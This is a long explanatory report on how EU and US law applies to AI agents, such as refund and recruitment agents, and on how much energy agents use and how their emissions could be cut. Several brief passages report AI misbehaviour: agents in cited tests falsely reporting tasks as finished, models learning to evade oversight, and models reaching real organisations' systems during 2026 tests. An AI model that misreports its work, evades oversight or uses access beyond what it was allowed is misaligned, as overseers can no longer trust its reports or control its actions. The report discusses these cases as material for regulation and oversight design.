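
The EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the Council approved on June 29, 2026, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. The timetable is now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
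| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on models |
| December 2, 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

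The Commission wanted to tie the high-risk dates to the availability of technical standards, which were running late, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Nannini and colleagues point out that more time does not by itself fill the gaps in those standards, which do not cover agents that delegate to other agents, build up memory across sessions or find new tools while running.

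The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives vendors of recruitment agents some incentive to release them before the duties begin and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

### Working out an agent's duties from its actions

Nannini and colleagues wrote their guide for providers in April 2026, before the amendment passed, so its dates are out of date but its method is not. They start from three questions: what field the agent works in, what it does to the outside world, and whose rights it affects. From these they derive nine common categories. The GDPR applies to nearly all of them, so the table leaves it out:

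| Agent | Typical action | Other EU rules it can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Pays a refund | AI Act transparency |
| Recruitment | Ranks applicants | AI Act high-risk duties |
| Coding | Writes and deploys software | Cyber Resilience Act, if the code goes into products |
| Finance | Pays an invoice | High-risk duties if it assesses creditworthiness; investment law if it gives advice |
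| Sales and marketing | Sends personal offers | AI Act transparency; ePrivacy Directive |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Copyright law |
| IT operations | Restarts or repairs a server | NIS2, a cybersecurity law for important sectors; high-risk duties in critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Suggests a diagnosis | Medical device law and high-risk duties |
| Personal assistant | Drafts replies to email | AI Act transparency; ePrivacy Directive |

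After identifying the category, the provider lists every action the agent can take, all the data it can read or create, each system it connects to and everyone it can affect. The provider then checks whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a smart product, publishes on a platform or operates in a regulated sector. The refund agent's order database, payment tool and email tool all process personal data, and the payment tool also involves payments law. If the retailer later lets the agent read fault data from an internet-connected kettle, the Data Act could apply, because it governs access to data from connected products.

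The full method has twelve steps, numbered from 0:

0. Decide whether the product is an AI system and, if several agents work together, how many systems it contains.
1. Identify who owes the duties for the general-purpose model, and obtain its documentation.
2. Classify the system's risk and record the reasons.
3. Set up a quality management system that continues after deployment.
4. Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
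5. Govern the data, including the logs and feedback that the agent generates.
6. Design the logging, transparency and human oversight, and decide which actions need approval.
7. Limit the agent's permissions outside the model.
8. Check whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies.
9. Map the other laws that the agent's actions trigger.
10. Assess conformity, sign the EU declaration and register the system.
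11. Monitor the agent for drift and report serious incidents.

For the refund agent, the AI Act does not require most of steps 3 to 7 or step 10, although limiting the agent's permissions would still be sensible. The order of the steps is also a little odd. The paper calls the inventory of actions the provider's foundational task but leaves it until step 9, and a provider can hardly classify an agent at step 2 without knowing what it does. A retailer would do better to start with the inventory. The method comes from legal analysis rather than a trial, so its cost to a small company is unknown.

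### Other laws that an agent can trigger

Data protection authorities have been quicker than AI regulators to write about agents. Nannini and colleagues describe a guide that the Spanish authority published in February 2026. Under the guide, a company that deploys an agent is responsible for the agent's data processing, however autonomously the agent acts. The company should also keep the agent's memories of different users and tasks apart, delete them on a schedule and be able to erase one person's data.

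The Spanish guide also adopts a rule of thumb from security research. Without human oversight, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting people. The refund agent arguably does all three, since it reads whatever customers write, opens their order records and pays money. The €100 limit caps the loss from any one fraudulent message, but nobody oversees smaller payments. To follow the rule strictly, the retailer would have to either assign a clerk to oversee refunds or take away one of the agent's three abilities.

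The Cyber Resilience Act covers software with a network connection, but it may not cover an agent that a company offers only as a web service. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of covered products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Most of the Act's other security duties begin on December 11, 2027. For an agent that is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product, Nannini and colleagues find no EU law that requires the provider to show in advance that the agent is safe for the people it affects.

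Compensation for harm is incomplete too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a financial agent that relies on outdated prices and loses a client's money. That example looks doubtful, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, and its recitals exclude pure economic loss and discrimination. A customer who never got a refund, or an applicant whom an agent rejected unfairly, would have to rely on other laws.

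Customers may also have agents. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. For instance, a consumer must explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, and it is unclear whether an agent can do so for them. If a customer's agent orders the wrong kettle, existing rules give little guidance on whether the customer, the agent's provider or the retailer should bear the loss.

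### Can a person oversee a long chain of actions?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, monitor it and intervene. It does not require a person to approve every action. How closely people must monitor the system depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use.

A monthly review of the recruitment agent's logs might be enough for interview bookings, since a recruiter can easily move an interview. It would come too late for a rejected applicant who has already taken another job. Nannini and colleagues argue that if an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk, someone must be able to step in before or during it. To avoid delaying everything else, the software can hold only the actions that depend on the disputed one. The agent could keep booking interviews for other candidates while a recruiter considers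 a rejection.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish two ways of involving a person. At a checkpoint, the software always stops at a set step. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop, for example because a CV is ambiguous. Escalation saves time but depends on the agent detecting the cases it can't handle. A checkpoint before every rejection is safer and gives auditors a fixed step to inspect. The paper separately grades actions by how hard they are to undo, so a provider might let the agent draft rejections freely but not send them.

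A checkpoint can still fail if the reviewer has too much to review. A recruiter with ten hours to check 2,000 proposed rejections has 18 seconds for each. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis in which Fink warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

Overseers cannot rely on the agent's own account of its work. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, cited in the same paper, agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. Models can also learn to evade oversight if their training rewards it. The logs therefore need to record what happened in the applicant database, independently of what the agent wrote about it. They also need enough detail to reconstruct a decision, but not so much personal data that they create a problem under the GDPR.

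### When does a changed agent need a new assessment?

A provider assesses a high-risk system before putting it on the market and the system needs a new assessment if it later undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Even a large change does not count if the provider specified it in advance and documented it.

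This works well for an ordinary software update, which somebody writes and releases on a particular day. Behavioural drift, a change in what an agent does after deployment, may not happen on any particular day. Suppose the recruitment agent remembers which of its suggested candidates the recruiters interview. The recruiters tend to pass over people with gaps in their careers, and after six months the agent ranks them lower. Nobody has changed the model or the instructions, but the agent now disadvantages many parents and people who have been ill.

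Nannini and colleagues separate three cases. If the agent chooses among tools the provider has documented, looks up documents or adapts within one conversation, and the provider tested for this, there is no substantial modification. If the agent retrains its model on what happens after deployment, and the assessment did not cover that, there may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is drift that emerges from memory or from unforeseen combinations of tools, as with the career gaps. The provider may have foreseen that memory would affect rankings, but not how. The Commission has not said whether that makes the change "foreseen".

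They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If a provider cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in the assessment, it cannot show that the agent remains accurate, robust and open to oversight. The provider also cannot test every possibility in advance, because an agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps has up to *kⁿ* possible sequences. With ten tools and six steps, that is up to a million.

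The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". A provider can avoid most drift by fixing the model version and tool list and clearing the agent's memory after each vacancy. If it wants to keep the memory, it can save regular snapshots and rerun the same test applications every week, including pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap. If the scores within those pairs move apart, it can restore an earlier snapshot. The Act does not require identical outputs every time. The conclusion therefore rules out only carelessly designed recruitment agents.

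However, tests like these find only the changes that someone thought to look for. Nannini and colleagues cite research by Rath that measured drift in groups of agents and found that performance did not decline steadily, so a few good months would not guarantee that the next will be good. They also report that validated methods for evaluating such systems barely exist. A cautious provider can make a good case that a simple agent is still within its assessed limits, but probably cannot do so for a group of agents with lasting memory and a changing set of tools.

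Because of the amendment, the paper's conclusion will hold only from December 2, 2027, although the paper presents it as current law. Until then, the AI Act's high-risk rules do not stop an employer from using a recruitment agent whose drift cannot be traced, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

### Do fixed purposes and fixed roles suit agents?

The Commission's confidence in the Act has limits. In its guidance, it calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and leaves room for further measures. But in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

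Gardhouse and colleagues disagree. They say the Act's approach arguably suits conventional AI but assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees asked. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Its performance depended heavily on the people it dealt with, which would have been hard to predict from a test before deployment. The Act's accuracy and robustness requirements would not have applied anyway, because running a vending machine is not a high-risk use.

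Osmond and Jego (2026) go further in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable, and that this undermines the Act's reliance on an intended purpose and on "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This is too strong, because a provider can foresee that an agent with a payment tool may pay the wrong person, even if it cannot foresee the exact path the agent will take to a refund. Osmond and Jego make a similar point when they criticise the UK's privacy regulator. They argue that an agent's instructions and tools limit what it can do, so developers are to blame if they grant it too much access.

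Osmond and Jego also argue that the line between provider and deployer disappears when a company takes a downloadable model, adds software that lets it act in a loop and connects it to a live database. Under the Act, however, that company is the provider, because it has built an AI system. An agent that finds its own tools is a better example of the problem. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, and the provider cannot have one with a supplier the agent has only just found.

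Missing information is another weak point. The firm that builds a recruitment agent relies on the model's developer to disclose the model's flaws, and the employer relies on both. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps in knowledge. An employer that sees only the final ranking may not notice that a new version of the model has started to misread foreign qualifications, and the developer may not notice either because it never sees the applicants.

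Classifying agents by use still seems right, because losing a job is serious enough to justify different rules from losing a kettle refund. The critics' case is strongest for assistants that can do almost anything, and for agents whose tools or memory change after the assessment. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by giving an agent a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, but this removes some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

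### Enforcement and the dispute over models in testing

National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The responsible unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

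Incident reporting follows the same division. Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office. *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (MLex) notes that the Commission has published a form for these reports. Providers of high-risk systems will report to national authorities under Article 73, and DLA Piper (2025) summarised the draft guidance on that article. Neither duty covers a refund agent that pays the wrong customers. If the agent also reveals their personal data, the retailer may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR.

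The first test of the new powers concerns models that their developers were still testing or evaluating. In several incidents in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to real organisations' computer systems during tests. Officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about incidents before making them public (Foo, 2026). The AI Office later judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

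Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) both report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The doubt arises because the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. But the Commission told Soares that duties to manage a model's systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

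The Act's text partly supports each side. Article 2(8) exempts testing, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act's definition of that phrase describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit a model that reached a stranger's server by accident very well. If the model was already on sale, the exemption should not help its developer. Whether it helps the developer of an unreleased model is an open question, and a power to withdraw products from the market is of limited use against a model that has not been released.

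Even for a released model, withdrawal may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests holding companies to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to reassess risks after serious incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, believes the legal powers are adequate but the AI Office lacks political backing, staff and expertise.

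Incident reporting has been uneven so far. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, according to Soares. OpenAI has filed the first serious incident report since the enforcement powers began, The Next Web reported. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk. By December 6 it was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

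### US state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report such incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

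None of the three laws regulates a deployed agent as such. A retailer has no duties under them, whether its agent pays refunds or ranks applicants. The agent's users benefit only indirectly, if the laws lead developers to make safer models. California's law is, however, clearer than the AI Act about internal use. It expressly requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, so a developer cannot avoid that duty by keeping a model off the market.

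Other state laws do apply to companies that use agents. California's 15-minute rule on customer service, for example, will cover the refund agent if the retailer serves customers there. A separate Illinois law, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell applicants when they use it. It would apply to the recruitment agent almost two years before the AI Act's high-risk duties do.

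## How much energy does an agent use, and how far can its emissions be cut?

Published measurements range from about 0.14 watt-hours (Wh) for a task on a website to 830 Wh, enough to boil about eight litres of water, for a programming task. Much of that range comes from differences in models, machines and methods, and none of the studies measured a customer-service agent. In a simulation with four electricity grids, agents that could wait up to a day for cleaner power emitted 58% less than the average across the grids. Companies can sometimes save more than that by using one agent instead of several, or by giving the model less text to read.

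### Why an agent uses more energy than a chatbot

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent runs its model again after every tool result, so the model rereads the earlier tokens each time.

Suppose the refund agent's first run reads 3,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 more. Five runs then read 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, or 25,000 in all. Ten runs would read 75,000, so twice as many steps means three times as much reading. In general, *n* runs that start with *s* tokens and add *a* at each step read this many:

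*ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

In a long task the second term dominates, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Providers reduce this energy use by caching, which means storing the results of processing earlier text and reusing them. In the five-run refund, the model processes only 7,000 fresh tokens and reuses stored results for the other 18,000. Cached tokens still use some energy, because the model reads the stored results for every token it writes.

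Programming agents read far more input than chatbots do. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) cites data from the programming agent GitHub Copilot, whose median request contains 68,000 input tokens, about 63,000 of them cached. The median chatbot prompt contains between 750 and 1,050 tokens.

An agent's server also draws power while the agent looks up an order or tests a program, even though the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model may be nearly idle. A provider with many customers can use that idle time to process other customers' requests, but a company running one agent on its own server cannot.

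### From energy to emissions

Operational carbon is the greenhouse gas that power stations emit to supply the electricity for a task. To calculate it, multiply the energy used in each place and period by the carbon intensity there at the time, and add up the results:

C = Σᵣ Σₜ E(r,t) × CI(r,t)

Here E(r,t) is the energy used on grid *r* during period *t*, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and CI(r,t) is the grid's carbon intensity in that period, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh. Yan, Li and Liu (2026), in *AgentDecarbonizer*, apply the formula to four grids in 15-minute periods. The grids' averages for 2025 differ by a factor of three:

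| Grid | Average carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 68 | Nuclear, wind, hydro |
| Austria | 164 | Hydro, wind, gas, solar |
| Great Britain | 174 | Wind, gas, nuclear |
| California | 208 | Solar, gas, wind, hydro |

A task that used 0.1 kWh in Finland and then 0.2 kWh in Austria would emit 0.1 × 68 + 0.2 × 164, or about 40 g.

Yan and colleagues leave the emissions from manufacturing chips and servers out of the formula because running a task at another time or place does not directly change those emissions. A company deciding whether to buy more efficient servers would have to count them.

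It also omits the water that data centres use for cooling. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this water use can be substantial and depends on the cooling system and the location. Moving a task to a cleaner grid could therefore increase its water use.

The energy figure may be incomplete too. Yan and colleagues count the energy used by the remote model but not by the user's own computer. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) accounts for the extra model runs that agents cause, but excludes the electricity used by search engines, databases and other tools. For the refund agent, that would leave out the order database, the payment system and the email service.

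### What GPU readings miss

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most complete measurements in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, published in September. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. They read the energy counters in the GPUs, main processors and memory, and compared the readings with those from a sensor for the whole server. Their agent attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

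The server drew 1,406 watts on average. The GPUs used 785 watts, the main processors 333 and memory 14, while the remaining 274 went to fans, power conversion and other parts. Measuring only the GPUs would have missed 44% of the energy. The missing share was 41–45% across the agent, a set of maths problems and ordinary chatbot requests. It would probably differ on another server, since this one had two unusually powerful main processors.

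Each programming task used about 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh), enough to run the server for about 35 minutes at its average power. The two GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was working and about 150 while the agent waited for a tool. The CPUs stayed busy during these waits because nearly half the tool calls were commands that often ran tests or other programs. Later steps used more energy because they took longer, while power hardly changed. Luo and colleagues think they probably took longer because the context kept growing.

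In their measurements, the agent used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times the 0.92 joules used by a busy chatbot server. Not all of this difference is inherent to agents. On the maths problems, which involved no tools, the same server used about 29.8 joules per token, 32 times the chatbot figure. In both the agent and maths runs, the server handled one request at a time, while the chatbot server handled up to about 20 together. The chatbot server's energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2 as requests rose from one to 16 a second.

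Tool waits and growing context may therefore explain only about a twofold difference, and the lack of sharing may explain much of the rest. A retailer that seeks digital sovereignty by moving its refund agent onto its own server gains control over the agent, but may use far more electricity per refund if the server is mostly idle.

Luo and colleagues also tested extended thinking, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. It increased the number of tokens by 75% on a hard set of maths problems and by 21% on an easier one. Energy per token stayed almost the same, so total energy rose almost in proportion. A retailer could reasonably switch extended thinking off for routine refunds, provided it checked that the agent made no more mistakes than before.

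### More energy does not buy a better agent

Krupp, Geißler and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents*, compared five agents that navigate websites. All five use open models, so it was possible to measure their energy directly. The researchers ran each agent five times on each of eight types of GPU, using Mind2Web, a set of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. The results on the most efficient GPU, with the agents' published success rates, were:

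| Agent | Energy for all tasks (kWh) | Tokens read (millions) | Steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWebGLM | 0.33 | 0.4 | 54% |
| MultiUI | 0.82 | 2.6 | 35% |
| MindAct | 1.22 | 312 | 44% |
| Synapse | 1.74 | 12 | 22% |
| Synatra | 3.31 | 39 | 16% |

AutoWebGLM used a tenth of Synatra's energy and chose the right step more than three times as often. It used more energy per token than any of the others, but it simplifies each web page first, so its model has much less text to process. Token counts can also mislead. MindAct processed eight times as many tokens as Synatra with slightly more than a third of the energy, because a tiny model processed most of them.

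The agents date from 2023 and 2024 and run on small models, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to the energy use of a current commercial agent. The figures also cover only GPU energy.

Where an agent runs can affect its emissions more than its design does. Krupp and colleagues converted their energy results into emissions for several countries. For the whole set of tasks, Synatra, the least efficient agent, would emit 66 g in Norway, while the more efficient AutoWebGLM would emit 149 g in the United States.

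Adding more agents also uses energy without much benefit. Astekin and colleagues tested four designs on five software development tasks, such as writing code, finding security flaws and extracting patterns from system logs. The simplest design sent a single query to a model. The others used one agent, two agents or a team of four with separate roles. The study covered 1,840 runs with six small open models on three machines.

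On average, one agent used 1.20 times as much energy as the single query, two agents used 3.06 times as much and four agents used 6.36 times as much. The single query was also the most accurate design on average for four of the five jobs. Four agents did best at finding security flaws, scoring 55.4% against 49.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 66 combinations of model, prompt and design with the best trade-offs between accuracy, energy and time, 59 used a single query or one agent.

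Improving the prompt sometimes produced gains that adding agents could not. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy at extracting log patterns from 3.4% to 54.3% and reduced energy use by 24% to 41%, depending on the machine. But examples increased energy use when the models wrote code, so a developer has to test each task separately.

The 1.20 figure is weak evidence about the energy use of an agent like the one that pays refunds. The single-agent design mostly wrapped the same query in agent software, without a long series of tool calls. The researchers also excluded the machines' idle power and switched off the agent software's store of earlier responses, which might have saved some model runs. The comparison is better evidence of how much energy extra agents add than of how much a single agent uses.

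*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a research review, calls the energy use of agents largely unexplored and suggests measuring energy per successful task. On a similar measure, energy per correct step, Synatra uses about 34 times as much as AutoWebGLM, instead of ten times. For refunds, such a measure would also count the energy used to correct a wrong refusal. Another gap in the research is the energy used by the software around the model. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) sets out a plan to measure this for five popular agent toolkits, but has no results yet.

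### Estimating energy from tokens and prices

Nobody outside the provider can directly measure how much energy a closed model uses, so researchers have to estimate it. Yan and colleagues started by counting tokens. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 60 tasks such as summarising papers, debugging code and making slides. The largest task used 8.4 million tokens over 103 model runs, and the smallest used 52,000 tokens. Input made up 99.1% of all tokens, and 94.6% of the input came from the cache.

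The energy estimate is based on an earlier study, which put a long GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens at 33.8 Wh. OpenAI charges six times as much for an output token as for an input token, and the estimate assumes that an output token also uses six times the energy. The prompt is then equivalent to 10,000 + 6 × 1,500 = 19,000 input tokens, or 0.00178 Wh each. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, so the estimate assumes that cached input uses a tenth of the energy.

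With these figures, a task with a million input tokens, 95% of them cached, works out like this:

| Type of token | Number | Wh per token | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 50,000 | 0.00178 | 89 Wh |
| Cached input | 950,000 | 0.000178 | 169 Wh |
| Output | 10,000 | 0.01067 | 107 Wh |
| **Total** | | | **365 Wh** |

The task would emit about 25 g in Finland and 76 g in California. Without the cache, it would use about 1,890 Wh, five times as much. The five-run refund would use 7,000 fresh tokens, 18,000 cached tokens and perhaps 500 output tokens. It would consume about 21 Wh and emit about 4 g in California.

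By the same method, running all 60 tasks in California on February 24, 2026, would emit 6.6 kg, or about 110 g per task. Yan and colleagues compare the total to driving a car for 25 km.

These totals could be badly wrong. Prices reflect competition and profit as well as electricity, and the starting figure of 33.8 Wh was an estimate for an earlier model. Even without these problems, estimates can be far off. When Krupp and colleagues estimated MindAct's energy use from its published design and then measured it, the estimate was seven times too high.

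Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Yan and colleagues estimated that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro emitted less than GPT-5.4 on the same tasks, partly because they counted fewer tokens for Gemini and partly because its input tokens cost $2 per million instead of $2.50. Their method uses price to estimate energy use, so a discount would lower the estimate even if energy use stayed the same.

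The percentage savings from waiting for cleaner electricity are much more reliable. If every token used a tenth of the energy that Yan and colleagues assumed, emissions would fall tenfold with or without waiting, so the percentage saved would stay the same. Savings from moving between grids, however, depend on the ratio of a cached token's energy use to a fresh one's.

### How much energy does a cached token use?

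Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues give a way to check that ratio. They derived a formula from the operations a model performs and fitted it to measurements of 13 open models on one type of GPU, with an average error of about 12%. For a given model it simplifies to:

energy = *a* × fresh input + *b* × output × (all input + ½ output) + *c* × output

The first term is the energy used to process new text. The second is the energy used to read the stored text each time the model generates a token, and caching does not reduce it. The third is the remaining energy used to generate each token. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the model's size and design.

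For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the token counts of Copilot's median request, the formula gives an estimated 1,788 joules without a cache. Caching cuts this to 669 joules, which is still 4.8 times the 138 joules of a request with only the 5,000 fresh tokens. Reading the cached text accounts for 86% of the energy used with caching.

Caching therefore saves 63% of the energy in this case, while the price-based ratios would put the saving at 82%. In the formula, a cached token in this request uses about a third as much energy as a fresh one, rather than the tenth implied by prices, and this fraction rises when the model writes more. If a third were right for the million-token task above, its total would roughly double, from 365 Wh to about 760 Wh.

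This shows that no fixed percentage can be right for every task, and suggests that a company should shorten the stored text where it can, for example by having the agent keep a summary of a long complaint instead of the entire exchange. It doesn't prove that the price-based ratio is wrong for GPT-5.4, because the formula covers models that use all their parameters for every token and fit on one GPU, and it doesn't account for a server that handles many requests together.

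### Waiting for cleaner electricity, or moving to it

Yan and colleagues' tool, AgentDecarbonizer, reduces emissions by choosing when and where a task runs. The user supplies the task and a deadline. A small model on the user's computer breaks the task into phases and makes a deliberately high estimate of how long it will take. Another component forecasts the carbon intensity of each grid. The tool then runs the agent during the cleanest 15-minute periods before the deadline and pauses it in between. It updates the forecast every hour and revises the time estimate as the agent progresses. If time is short, it runs the task immediately.

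Moving a task that has already started carries a penalty, because the cache usually stays behind. The new data centre has to process the stored text again. Moving reduces emissions only if:

(energy left + energy to rebuild the cache) × new carbon intensity < energy left × current carbon intensity

Take a task in California with 200 Wh of work left and 100,000 cached tokens. Reprocessing them as fresh input would add 100,000 × (0.00178 − 0.000178), or about 160 Wh:

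| Choice | Energy | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in California | 200 Wh | 208 g/kWh | 42 g |
| Move to Finland | 360 Wh | 68 g/kWh | 24 g |
| Move to Great Britain | 360 Wh | 174 g/kWh | 63 g |

Moving the task to Finland cuts emissions, but moving it to Great Britain raises them, even though Great Britain's electricity is cleaner than California's. For this task, the new grid would have to be below about 116 g/kWh for a move to cut emissions. With more than about 820 Wh of work left, moving to Great Britain would also cut emissions, because the penalty stays the same while the saving grows. Yan and colleagues likewise found that their longer workloads moved more often. If cached tokens use more than a tenth of the energy of fresh ones, the penalty is smaller relative to the remaining work, and the tool moves tasks less often than it should.

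To test the tool, they combined the 60 tasks into six long workloads and replayed the recordings against grid data for February 2026, starting at every hour of the day. They compared the results with two alternatives. One was the average of running the work on each of the four grids, and the other was to use whichever grid was cleanest at the start:

| Deadline | Saving against the four-grid average | Saving against the cleanest grid at the start |
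|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 57.9% | 37.5% |
| 3 hours | 34.9% | 3.3% |

Together, the two columns imply that choosing the cleanest grid at the start saves about 33%. With three hours to spare, the rest of the tool adds very little, so it is only worth using when the deadline is long.

All the workloads finished on time, and the tool ran in at most about five minutes on a small desktop computer drawing 15 watts. Forecasts were off by an average of 3.3% for the next hour and 16.3% for 24 hours ahead, so the hourly updates matter.

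The tool used California's grid most, even though it had the highest average carbon intensity in 2025. Its intensity varies widely over the day and sometimes falls below that of the other grids. The annual averages in the examples above are therefore only a rough guide, and a company that always sent its work to Finland would miss some of the savings.

The moves took place only in a simulation. GPT-5.4's customers cannot choose where each request runs, except through an option meant for data residency. Google Cloud lets customers choose a location for some models, though the law may limit where a European retailer can send its customers' data.

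Estimates based on a grid's average carbon intensity can also be wrong. When a data centre takes on extra work, some power station has to produce more, and it may burn gas even if most of the grid's electricity is nuclear. The real saving from a move could then be much smaller than the calculated one. It could also be larger, for example if the extra work used solar power that would otherwise go to waste. If thousands of companies moved their agents to the same clean grid, they would soon use up the spare data-centre capacity there.

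### What a retailer could save

An agent answering a customer about a cracked kettle can't delay its reply until midday in California, and even the 3-hour result overstates what delay could save on this kind of work. Here, most of the available saving comes from choosing a clean grid. Delay suits jobs that nobody needs immediately, such as a weekly report on which products customers return most.

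Design changes can also cut emissions from tasks that can't wait for cleaner power. On the averages that Astekin and colleagues report, replacing a team of four agents with one would cut energy use by about 81%, a larger saving than AgentDecarbonizer achieves when tasks can wait a full day. Simplifying what the agent reads, as AutoWebGLM does, may also make it more accurate. These savings combine with those from a cleaner grid, so an agent that uses half the energy on a grid with half the carbon intensity emits a quarter as much.

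A retailer that runs its own model can check such savings with a meter on the server. A retailer that rents a closed model receives counts of uncached input, cached input and output tokens with each reply, so it can see whether a change has reduced the number of tokens the agent reads and writes. It cannot reliably convert those counts into energy without figures that only the provider has.

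## Does any rule require an agent's energy use to be reported or limited?

No EU rule requires anyone to report or limit the energy that a particular agent uses, either for one refund or over a year. The existing duties apply earlier in the chain, to the company that develops the model and the company that runs the data centre:

| Where the electricity goes | Who must measure it | Who sees the figure | EU-wide limit |
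|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The model's developer | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | None |
| Running the data centre | The operator, if the centre is large enough | Authorities; the public sees mostly totals until labels begin in 2027 | None yet |
| Running the agent or paying one refund | Nobody | Nobody | None |

Separate rules require some large companies to report emissions for the whole business, which can include emissions from the cloud services they buy. The companies do not have to show how much of the total comes from an agent.

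### What a model's developer must record

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, this must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used.

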